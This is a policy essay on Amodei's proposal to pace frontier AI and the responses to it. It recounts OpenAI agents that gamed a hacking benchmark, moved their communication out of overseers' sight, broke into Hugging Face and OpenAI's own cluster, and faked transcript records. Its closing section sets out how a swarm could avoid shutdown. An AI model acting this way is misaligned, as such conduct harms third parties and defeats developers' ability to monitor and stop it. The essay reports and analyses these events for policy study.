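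This idea has merit because it ties the speed of development to something that safety depends on, and nobody has to guess the right speed limit in advance. The limit would also depend on how many evaluators there are and how thorough they want to be. A company in a hurry would therefore have good reason to support a larger team of evaluators, but just as much reason to choose evaluators who ask for less.

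### Coordination with authoritarian governments

In the third step, the United States and other democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Parekh lists four possible agreements and how likely Amodei considers each:

- A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons is feasible.
- Testing of models before release, through a global standards body, would be hard to enforce.
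- A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the SALT treaties, is just on the edge of possible.
- A full pause is unlikely any time soon.

Only the speed limit is clearly pacing in Amodei's sense, which he distinguishes from a pause. The ban would restrict one use of AI without slowing its development. Testing before release might slow companies down, depending on how long the tests took and whether a company could release a model despite a bad result. So the agreement most likely to succeed would not address the problem that prompted his essay, though it might get the governments used to negotiating.

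SALT stands for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the 1970s to cap their missile launchers. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. Satellite images may show a large data centre, but not whether its computers are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. Amodei acknowledges that verification is a serious challenge and makes the third step conditional on what is possible. He does not propose a method of checking, or say whether China would have to admit embedded evaluators as American companies would.

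Until there is such an agreement, he thinks, democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over authoritarian countries permits, so he wants to make that lead as large as possible. The United States would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and crack down on smuggling and on remote access to chips. It would also act against model theft and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. He gives a window of three to five years. The size of the lead also limits the second step. If the lead is shorter than the extra year or two he hopes to gain, an agreement among American companies cannot provide all of that time unless China slows down as well.

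Amodei writes that the steps "do not need to be taken strictly in order". That is true of some parts. Governments could ban the use of AI for biological weapons before American companies agreed on a safety standard, and Congress could regulate companies that had never admitted an evaluator. But an agreement to slow down is of little use if nobody can tell who is keeping it, so embedded evaluators, or something that does the same job, have to be in place by the time a limit takes effect.

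### How concrete the plan was

Apart from Anthropic's own commitment, the plan Amodei announced consisted of proposals he wanted others to agree to, and he left most of their terms open.

Amodei set no maximum rate of improvement or minimum interval between models, either in his own statement of the steps or in the detail Parekh summarized. He also deliberately set no cap on computing power, because he thought companies could game one. The example about sandboxing comes closest to a capability threshold. To turn it into a rule, somebody would have to decide which sandboxes count, how often a model must escape from them, which alignment properties it then needs, and who is competent to certify those properties. The last two decisions are the hardest, because researchers have no agreed test for whether a capable model is aligned.

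Amodei gave no deadline for the second or third step, even though he forecast that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet as early as March 2027. An agreement that companies reach in 2028 could therefore come too late.

Amodei also named no penalty for a company that broke the common standards or sent its evaluators home. Only the embarrassment of going back on its own commitment held Anthropic to it, and seven months earlier the company had gone back on its promise to pause. His June proposal was firmer on this point because it would have let the government block a release. The September essay has a wider aim but offers fewer ways to achieve it. Amodei did not propose principles for legislation until his second essay, in November.

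Karpf (2026) wrote in his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the proposals have "the vague shape of a good idea" but fail in the details. This seems too harsh about the missing speed limit. A checkpoint does not need one, because it slows a company only when the company cannot show that its model is safe, and any number Amodei picked by himself would have been arbitrary. Expecting a treaty in a 3,800-word essay is also unreasonable. But the criticism is fair about who decides. Amodei could have named the body that would certify a model, or at least said whether it should be public or private, without knowing how fast AI ought to advance.

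### A new model under the plan

Suppose an American company begins training a new model. The company may start when it likes and use as many chips as it can afford. If it has embedded evaluators, they can examine the training environments. If they find that the model is learning to cheat on its tasks, they tell the company, and they may tell the public. The managers then decide whether to stop and repair the environments or continue and hope to correct the cheating later.

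When training ends, M2 turns out to be an excellent programmer, and the managers want to use it at once to help build its successor, M3. This is recursive self-improvement, what Amodei most wants to slow, and the evaluators may well object. But his example has the same gap as his June proposal, because the company needs a certificate before it releases the model but not before it uses the model in-house. Unless the companies had agreed on some further limit, the managers would again decide. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development, and whether to use M2 to build M3 is one of those decisions.

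Next, testers discover that M2 can break out of common sandboxes. If the second step is in force, the company must not release the model until someone certifies its alignment. This is the first point at which an outsider could impose a delay. Amodei does not say who the outsider would be, but it could be a government agency, an industry body or METR. A government can stop a company from selling a model. Parekh recalls that in June the US government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. But if the standards were voluntary, the company could presumably release M2 without a certificate and accept the criticism.

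How much the certificate would slow progress depends on whether the company needs it to release a model or to start training the next one. Suppose that training a model takes four months and certifying it takes six. If the company needs the certificate only for release, customers get M2 in month ten, but the company can start training the next model, M3, in month four and finish it in month eight. Its models improve as fast as before, and the public gets them later. If the company must have M2 certified before it starts training M3, M3 is not ready until month fourteen, and each generation takes ten months rather than four. Only this stricter rule would slow the rate at which the company improves its models, which Amodei said must happen, but his example of a checkpoint is the looser rule.

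If a Chinese company were about to overtake M2 while M2 waited for its certificate, somebody would have to decide whether the lead had run out and M2 should go ahead, because Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only while they have a lead. He does not assign that decision to anyone, though the US government is the obvious candidate, since M2's developer could hardly be neutral.

None of these later stages existed in September 2026. If M2 had been Anthropic's next model, METR could have reported that the company was moving too fast, and Amodei and his colleagues would have decided whether to slow down.

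## How others answered: agreement, demands for more, and opposition

Anthropic could admit evaluators on its own, but the rest of Amodei's plan depended on other people. Some of them approved of it within hours, while others wanted a pause or a much longer slowdown. A third group thought any slowdown would be a mistake, and a fourth cared less about the speed of AI than about who would set it.

### Agreement

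Sam Altman agreed on the day of publication that "we need to pace the frontier". He called promising evaluators employee-like access a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same". Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, posted "Dario is right." Grech (2026) points out in *Dario Is Right* that Musk gave up nothing by posting this.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, posted that the essay "points towards the right path forward", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reported that he thought the details needed refining. Parekh's *AI: The Week AI Asked Itself to Slow Down, and Nobody Did* (2026) reported that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, welcomed deliberate pacing but warned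 that the benefits of AI must not end up with a handful of entities. Nadella also supported more outside testing in an internal memo, and Microsoft published a 37-page manual on how it develops its AI and how it intends the AI to behave.

Of the four, only Altman promised to do something Amodei had asked for. He said he would admit evaluators, which does not slow development. None of the four agreed to delay training a model or to take longer over it. Approval does not always lead to restraint. Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause and founded xAI the same year.

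Altman's support meant more because, by 15 September, OpenAI had backed a bipartisan plan in the House of Representatives to legally require outside safety assessors inside the big AI companies. Parekh calls it the first federal mandate OpenAI has supported. Unlike the promise to pause that Anthropic went back on, a law would bind companies even if they changed their minds. Grech complains that neither Altman nor Musk defended pacing after President Trump attacked it on 14 September. That is unfair to Altman, since OpenAI's support for the House plan became public the next day.

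Pacing may also appeal to people who want AI to advance quickly. Rao (2026) writes in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI." This adapts a saying from military training, which warns that people who hurry lose more time repairing their mistakes than they save. The US government's twenty-day halt on Anthropic's best models in June was a small example of such lost time, and a serious accident could provoke a much longer ban. So someone who wants new medicines as soon as possible might accept a delay of months to avoid a stoppage of years. The argument only supports a delay shorter than the stoppage it prevents, though, and it would not persuade an accelerationist to accept a decade-long slowdown.

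### Demands for more

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, thinks Amodei's plan is too weak because safety work will take much longer than the extra year or two he hopes to gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The group does not believe that researchers are "just a year or two away" from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. Lifland was replying to Amodei's follow-up essay of November, in which Amodei has the same target and says that the right choices could make the risks "very small". In September Amodei had hoped only for a large reduction in the risk, which could still leave it far from very small, so part of the group's disagreement with his original plan comes from this difference in standards.

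The estimate of many years leads Lifland to a different plan. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would need an international deal. He wants it to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate. He thinks American developers should start again only if China seems determined to race whatever happens. They should then go as slowly as they can without losing, while the United States looks for ways to slow China down.

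Amodei rejects this. In November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland's plan is a gamble because China might use the pause to catch up, leaving the United States less room to go slowly afterwards. The gamble makes sense if only a deal with China can provide enough time. If a year or two would be enough, and the US lead is that long, the pause would risk that lead unnecessarily.

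They also disagree about what to limit. Amodei prefers checkpoints, whereas the AI Futures Project would cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, which Amodei thinks they could game. Lifland thinks governments should be able to block a dangerous model, but that contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. An inspector can measure computing power without deciding whether a model is aligned. Amodei's worry that companies will cheat is reasonable, and so is Lifland's worry that nobody knows how to judge whether a model passes a checkpoint.

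The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause because he thinks the danger is very close. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his estimates, which, like Hubinger's 10 percent, are personal judgements. Without a slowdown, Christiano sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year, and significantly more than a 10 percent chance that people lose control of AI in that time. Assuming that nothing short of superintelligence could escape human control, the two figures imply that he sees at least a three in ten chance that a superintelligence built that quickly would escape.

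Christiano's reason for pausing now rather than later doesn't depend on those exact numbers. He says that if a company built a very powerful model and then held it back for safety, there is a good chance somebody would steal the model or the techniques behind it. This is a serious problem for Amodei's checkpoints, because his example stops a company only after it has built a model that can escape from sandboxes, and the company must then guard the model for as long as certification takes. It is also a problem for anyone who wants to race to beat China, because China may also get superintelligence if a company builds it without being able to protect it.

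A third demand came on 18 November in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Its signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and complain that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists and included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatures, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86*.

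Someone who wants a pause and someone who wants no slowdown at all could both sign that statement, since both can think that Anthropic ignores its own warnings. The signatures are therefore poor evidence of support for a stronger plan. The complaint itself is harder to answer, because Amodei wrote that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all", and Anthropic is pursuing it. He can reply that stopping alone would only let someone less careful take the lead, but that reply will become less convincing if the companies never reach an agreement.

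### Arguments against slowing down

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. He objected two days before the essay appeared, during the uproar over Jacob Coxon's resignation. At a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September, he attributed the talk about cybersecurity to new products the industry was preparing to sell. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked (quoted in Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*).

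That remark was about motives, but Huang gave his reasons the following week at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. *黄仁勋发声* (Long Yue, 2026) reports them at length. He began with failed predictions. Experts had said AI would replace radiologists within five years, but hospitals now need more radiologists than ever. Others had said AI would write 90 percent of all code within a year, or that half of entry-level jobs would vanish within nine months. People had also called GPT-2 and Llama 3 too dangerous to release. Huang concluded that such forecasts express a fear of the unknown and have no scientific basis, although he said the safety part of Amodei's essay deserved serious attention.

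Yann LeCun, formerly the head of AI at Meta, made a similar point about Amodei, saying that Amodei was already calling GPT-2 too dangerous in 2019. A record of false alarms is a good reason to want more evidence for the next alarm. But most of Huang's examples are about jobs, and how fast jobs disappear depends on employers and customers as well as on what AI can do. The prediction about code was too broad and wrong about the date, but by June Claude was writing the large majority of Anthropic's code. Amodei's case also relies partly on an event that has already happened, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

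Huang also thinks that recursive self-improvement sounds more mysterious than it is. He describes it as a set of sensible techniques, such as letting a model build up skills, reflect on its mistakes and train on AI-generated data. Engineers can adjust a small part of a model without retraining the rest, and later retrain the whole model on what it has learned. He argues that a company can do all this internally, as long as it evaluates the product before release and makes sure that nothing has got worse. He is right that each step is ordinary engineering, but the steps can still compound, and tests before release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

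Huang's best argument, which he made later in September, is that if the companies insist they cannot control their products, "we have to shut the labs down" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*). This is awkward for Amodei, because if Anthropic can control its models, it seems to have no need to slow down, and if it can't, slowing down seems far too little. Amodei's answer is that control is a matter of degree. Companies can mostly manage today's models, but they may not manage next year's unless their methods improve first. In that situation a slower pace makes sense and a shutdown does not, although someone who shares Christiano's estimates might think the shutdown Huang described is the right policy.

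In an interview with CBS News, Huang put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero and said the industry should go as fast as it can. Dina (2026) notes in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that he had earlier said companies that felt out of control should pause or pace their work. Nobody can know that the chance is exactly zero, but Amodei's argument would hold even if it were, because avoiding the botnet he fears could be reason enough to slow down.

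Huang's stronger argument is that a slowdown might delay AI's benefits. Self-driving cars, he says, already have a tenth as many accidents as human drivers, and AI is already superhuman at some tasks in drug discovery. If that is right, every month of delay means more deaths. But his examples are specialised systems, and Amodei wants to slow the most capable general-purpose models, so a limit on those would not affect self-driving cars. The delay would do the most harm where medicine needs general models that can reason and run experiments, which is work Amodei himself hopes AI will do.

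President Trump opposed pacing more fiercely than Huang did. On 14 September he called the danger of AI a hoax and efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same day he phoned Huang, who was on stage at the summit, and told the audience that data centres would be the oil of the next 20 to 25 years. Other Republicans were less certain. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said on the Sunday that Congress would not lead on the issue, and conceded on the Monday that guardrails might "potentially" be necessary.

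Amodei takes one of Trump's arguments seriously. Trump said that the United States must keep its lead over China, as CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) reported, and he thought a slowdown would give that lead away. At its strongest, the argument is that only the countries that join an agreement would slow down, so the others could overtake them and decide how the world uses the technology. Amodei accepts much of this, since he would let democracies slow down only as far as their lead permits. Parekh, who sides with Huang about slowing down, writes of this concession that "the pause stops where the lead stops". The remaining dispute is over how long the lead is and whether China would ever agree to slow down too.

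Another worry is that pacing rules would protect the companies already in front. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, argues that audits, incident reports and approval before release are manageable for companies with plenty of lawyers and good connections in government. He writes that a $100 million training run is a negligible expense for Anthropic but could ruin a startup. But if the rules apply only to training runs of that size, as in some of the bills he mentions, most startups will never have to obey them. The rules would instead hurt the few challengers that can afford to approach the frontier but aren't rich enough to comply easily. Those are also the companies most likely to take customers from Anthropic and OpenAI, so Trent's worry still applies, though to fewer companies than he suggests.

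### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but he objects to a company in the race deciding how to restrain it. He writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the AI industry to regulate itself and supports only regulation that would give Anthropic an advantage. Karpf expects Anthropic's proposals to change "if-and-when they get in Anthropic's way".

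Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants self-regulation. In June Amodei asked for a law that would let the government block a model, and in September he asked for regulation of every frontier company in the United States. Karpf has a stronger case when he complains that Amodei wants the government to require every company to carry out the tests and audits that Anthropic already does. Such a law would bind all the companies, but Anthropic would have designed it and would find it easiest to obey. That might still be better than no law, and Anthropic's practices might be good, but a legislator would have to check this independently, which is difficult when the industry employs most of the experts.

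Karpf cites an alternative from Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American regulator for consumer protection and competition. Khan points out that the Commission could do much more to enforce regulations and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause. Unlike Amodei's approach, hers could start before the companies reach an agreement, and it would give a company that expects to pay for damage a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. Liability might even cover accidents with models that are not on sale, since one such accident harmed an outside company, Hugging Face. But it works badly for the disasters that worry Amodei most, because a company may not have the money to pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and after a bad enough catastrophe there may be nobody left to sue. Khan's proposal would therefore deal best with frequent,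 smaller harms, and governments could adopt it alongside a limit on the speed of AI development.

Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, thinks AI companies stoke fears of extinction to avoid discussing actual harms such as autonomous weapons. If she is right, letting companies set the pace also lets them choose which dangers the public argues about. A slowdown would not make autonomous weapons less lethal, but a government can regulate weapons and frontier models at the same time, so her criticism gives no reason to reject a slowdown.

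### Anthropic's motives and its stock market listing

In *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, Stan (2026) reports that Trump asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want the government to regulate them. Critics have several answers, all involving money. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and, according to Karpf, boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Investors who hear that a product is powerful enough to be dangerous may conclude that it is also valuable. Trent describes a loop in which Anthropic releases the most capable model it can, publishes a report on how dangerous such models are, and then asks for rules that only a handful of companies can afford. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, calls this a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

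The investor Michael Burry also calls the warnings hype ahead of stock market listings, and adds that a slowdown could hide that growth is already slowing. But he thinks incumbents benefit from fast competition, whereas Trent thinks they benefit from pacing. If critics can attribute both racing and slowing down to greed, the accusation is little help in judging which is wise.

Some of the evidence supports the critics. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when keeping it might have meant losing the lead. It also spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Trent. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but still observes that he "is not worried enough to delay going public". Amodei compares poorly with Altman on this point, because Altman said at the time that it would be unwise for OpenAI to list then.

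Other evidence counts against the charge. In June, days after Amodei asked for a government power to block dangerous models, the government blocked Anthropic's own. His September essay led the president to attack him by name, which few companies would want shortly before going public. Altman and Musk would also have had little reason to support a scheme that helped Anthropic at their expense. Their support doesn't rule out the other half of the charge, that the scheme helps all the leading companies against newcomers.

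Amodei was already answering critics of his "doom marketing" in June, and in September he wrote that Anthropic's support for regulation had brought accusations of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". Some critics say he stokes fear to protect his market position, a charge also made about his January essay. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the writer saanyaojha replies, "I don't buy it." She thinks he feels obliged to describe what he believes is coming.

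Amodei's argument could be sound even if he is making it out of self-interest. Trent, who accuses Anthropic of selling fear, still accepts that swarms of agents are a real security problem and that recursive self-improvement is a real problem of control. Huang could likewise be right about radiologists even though he has a financial motive to oppose a slowdown. Bomey notes that Huang can sell more chips if AI faces fewer restrictions, and on the Monday after the essay an index of semiconductor companies fell by almost 6 percent while Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta rose.

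Amodei's motives matter on questions that outsiders can't check, such as how fast Anthropic's models are improving or how often they misbehave. Because he has money at stake, readers should trust him less on these questions than they would trust an independent observer with the same access, though they can judge the rest of his argument for themselves.

### The questions in dispute

This disagreement is partly about values, such as how many delayed cures a given reduction in risk is worth, which no experiment can settle. But six of the questions are factual, and a person's answers to them largely determine which of the four positions looks right.

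1. *Will more capable agents still behave as badly as those in the Hugging Face incident, and how soon could they do catastrophic damage?* Amodei fears that they could in 2027, and Christiano fears something worse on a similar timescale. Huang thinks that forecasts like these have no scientific basis.
2. *Are capabilities improving faster than people can check them?* Huang believes that ordinary testing before release is enough. Amodei, Lifland and Christiano do not.
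3. *How much time does safety work need?* Amodei asks for an extra year or two. If the AI Futures Project is right that it will take many years, American companies cannot provide the time by themselves.
4. *Will companies accept restraint when it costs them something?* Amodei and Altman have offered to begin voluntarily. Karpf expects companies to drop such promises once they become inconvenient, and what Anthropic and OpenAI have done since September is some evidence either way.
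5. *What would China do?* It might join a slowdown, overtake companies that slow down, or steal models from companies that race.
6. *Would the rules keep out newcomers?* That depends on which companies the rules cover and how much it costs to comply, neither of which Amodei's plan settles.

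## Whether the Hugging Face incident supports the forecast

Amodei's fear of an internet-wide botnet in 2027 starts from what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) admitted responsibility on 21 July, and on 26 August it and a team of outside investigators published longer accounts. We now know a good deal about how the agents misbehaved, but much less about what a stronger swarm of agents would do.

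### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit one specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag", to prove that it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it left off the filters that stop its public models from hacking. About 95 percent of the agents in the incident were copies of an internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

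Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of them had never been solved by any of the company's models. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone and without the internet, but the agents found a way online and discovered that they could leave one another messages on a shared system.

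Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The three investigators, from METR and the safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they got the flag, so hundreds of them set out to deceive it. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and received full marks.

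Some of the agents thought Hugging Face might hold clues about the grader. They broke into its servers on 11 July, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack. They divided up the work, and a few coordinated the others. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

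Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. By then agents had attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led staff to the agents.

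OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the staff who repaired the system wiped the board without realising what it was. Other agents built a new one within days.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and used four accounts on other online services. OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected. The damage was small for the scale of the intrusion, partly because the agents used their deep access to Hugging Face's systems mainly to look for information about a test.

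### Devotion or a narrow goal

Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective", and some of what they did fits the phrase. Some agents recruited others that had little time left, persuading them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but teach the group something. One agent told another to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath". Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that more than 90 percent quickly joined the attack.

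OpenAI first interpreted the incident differently. In July it described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test and "going to extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". On this interpretation, the agents went to excess in passing tests and working together because training had rewarded them for the first and, in some cases, the second, not because they had any loyalty or ambition.

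The evidence about motives favours the second reading. The investigators had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak. It found an interest in the grader in 97 and a wish to help other agents in only 21, although the investigators did not have time to check these results carefully. The sacrifices also look less fanatical given that "permadeath" meant failing a test. Some of the volunteers thought their own task was already lost, and one reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Another agent prepared a risky experiment for the group, but deleted it minutes before handing in its own answer because the experiment might have made it fail the task.

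Treating software as a person can also mislead. Language models learn to write from people, so a model that cooperates with copies of itself will probably describe this as people describe a team. When an agent writes that it is being "altruistic", that helps to predict what it will do next, but it does not show that the agent feels devotion. The investigators faced a version of this problem. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they worry that this made the agents seem better coordinated than they were.

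The narrow reading is only a little more reassuring than Amodei's, because it still means that a swarm can do serious damage even if its agents don't aim to cause harm. The agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task, and one wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another hesitated for the same reason, then carried on once a fellow agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical", but this did not stop the others.

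The narrow reading still matters for the forecast, because agents that want to pass a test will take over computers only if this helps them pass, and they have no reason to keep the computers afterwards. Agents would maintain a persistent botnet only if they had a goal they could never finish, or one that more computers would always help them achieve. The second kind of goal is easy to imagine, because 66 of the 100 agents also showed a general interest in acquiring infrastructure or login details.

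### What METR concluded and could not establish

The investigators traced the behaviour to a combination of circumstances. Agents looked for ways to cheat because they had been given impossible tasks. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once and let some run for days, which gave them time to organise. They were also mistaken about the grader, so they kept going long after they had the answers.

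OpenAI also traces the behaviour to training, a cause that would be harder to remove. Elaborate cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and the training reinforced the cheating. The company believes the communication began as a side effect of teaching models to work in teams. If so, repairing the test would not be enough, because the agents had learned these behaviours before they took it.

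In later experiments, OpenAI's researchers ran the test with the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT, and attempts to compromise infrastructure were more than a hundred times rarer. The incident is therefore better evidence about models that companies test in-house with few safeguards than about models on sale. Amodei still has reason to worry, because every frontier company has to test its models' hacking ability.

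OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on seven questions to investigate, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done more severe harm in other circumstances. Amodei needs an answer to the last question, because his fear of a catastrophe assumes that the agents' scruples would not stop them.

The little evidence available is mixed. The agents had some scruples, but nobody could have predicted which ones. One agent found that it could delete machines Hugging Face was using and held back because of the "huge ethical risks", but it continued to use its stolen access. Others rejected a plan to email a dataset's owner because they considered it manipulation of a real person, while the group was breaking into the company that hosted the data.

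The investigation had other limits. OpenAI had cut off access to the main model, so the investigators could not run experiments on it. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had faked part of the record of their actions, though only in small trials as far as the investigators could tell. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, which excluded the later attack on its own network. It could also redact their report, although they write that the report notes any important redactions.

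### Incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere

Other cases make it easier to judge whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Anthropic's four break-ins are less severe because testers had assured Claude that it was in a simulation, which gave it some reason to think its targets were not real. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, knew they were attacking a real company.

Such behaviour also seems rare. Anthropic's first search found about one case in every 47,000 test transcripts. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents within days, and a single agent started the message board that 1,200 of them used. Once agents can communicate, a habit that is rare in agents working alone can spread through the whole group, so a low rate of misbehaviour among separate agents is a poor guide to how often a swarm will misbehave.

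The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens more cases of agents violating their developers' intentions, across all the major AI companies. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, also disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October the institute published a study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an attack of this kind.

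The institute's most relevant finding for the forecast, from 28 September, is that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain (the shared components programmers build their products from) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Amodei assumed only that misalignment would stay at a similar level, and OpenAI's next major model was worse in this respect. This is early evidence. OpenAI had had only about two months since the incident to change how it trains models, and a model may behave differently in a simulation than on a real network. But the finding is evidence against the hope that companies would quickly learn from the incident.

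### A stronger model and a harder network

The other half of Amodei's assumption, that agents would become much more capable, has held up well. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On 1 December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest simulated attack.

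The institute spent five months building this network, called Zero Energy, with a security firm. It follows many of the practices that experts recommend, and its builders did not plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of the runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the July attack, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and $168 of model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

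Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026).

The first condition hardly weakens Amodei's forecast, because OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards on its agents in July, and he is worried about models that behave badly inside the companies. The missing security team matters far more. The AI Security Institute has said of its simulated networks in general that a model faces no penalty for setting off an alert, but on a real network an alert may lead someone to shut the attacker out. The setup error is harder to assess, because it makes the result less impressive as a break-in from outside, but a real attacker may also start with a stolen password.

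Results from tests on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 39 percent of the hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. Still, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for hacking ability, and the institute thinks its own results support this rating. OpenAI applies the rating to a model that can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

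### From one network to the whole internet

The Zero Energy result shows that a model can take over one well-built company network if nobody interferes. Cost would not prevent it from attacking many more, since a thousand similar networks at $168 each would come to $168,000, less than half the value of the free computing credits that METR and Redwood's investigators used while studying the July incident. Defenders might also respond too slowly to stop it. Hugging Face needed about two days from the first break-in to shut the agents out, and GPT-6.2 Astra typically finished its attack on Zero Energy in less than one.

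But the internet consists of a vast number of separately run systems with different software and owners. A flaw in a widely used program can let an attacker into many of them at once, which is how a botnet could grow quickly. Shared software also helps defenders, because once the program's maker fixes the flaw, everyone who installs the update is protected from it. An attacker who wants to take over the entire internet must get into almost every system and stay there, which nearly reverses the common saying that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender must succeed every time.

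Before the swarm finished, companies would disconnect infected machines, change passwords and restore systems from backups, and network operators would block the traffic that controls the botnet. Defenders can also use AI. Hugging Face used its own open-source models to reconstruct the July attack, and OpenAI afterwards gave the company access to stronger ones. A botnet could still survive for a long time on machines whose owners responded slowly or not at all, which would be a serious problem but well short of controlling the internet.

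The agents also depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off. When most of them stopped running on 12 July, the attack faded before Hugging Face had locked out the rest. Hijacked machines can keep following simple instructions without AI, but a botnet that adapts to its opponents needs a powerful model running somewhere, and most household computers cannot run one. To avoid being switched off, a swarm would have to stay hidden from its developer, take control of the developer's computers, or steal a copy of the model and run it elsewhere. The July agents made some progress towards the first two, since OpenAI took a week to notice them and they gained control of one of its research clusters.

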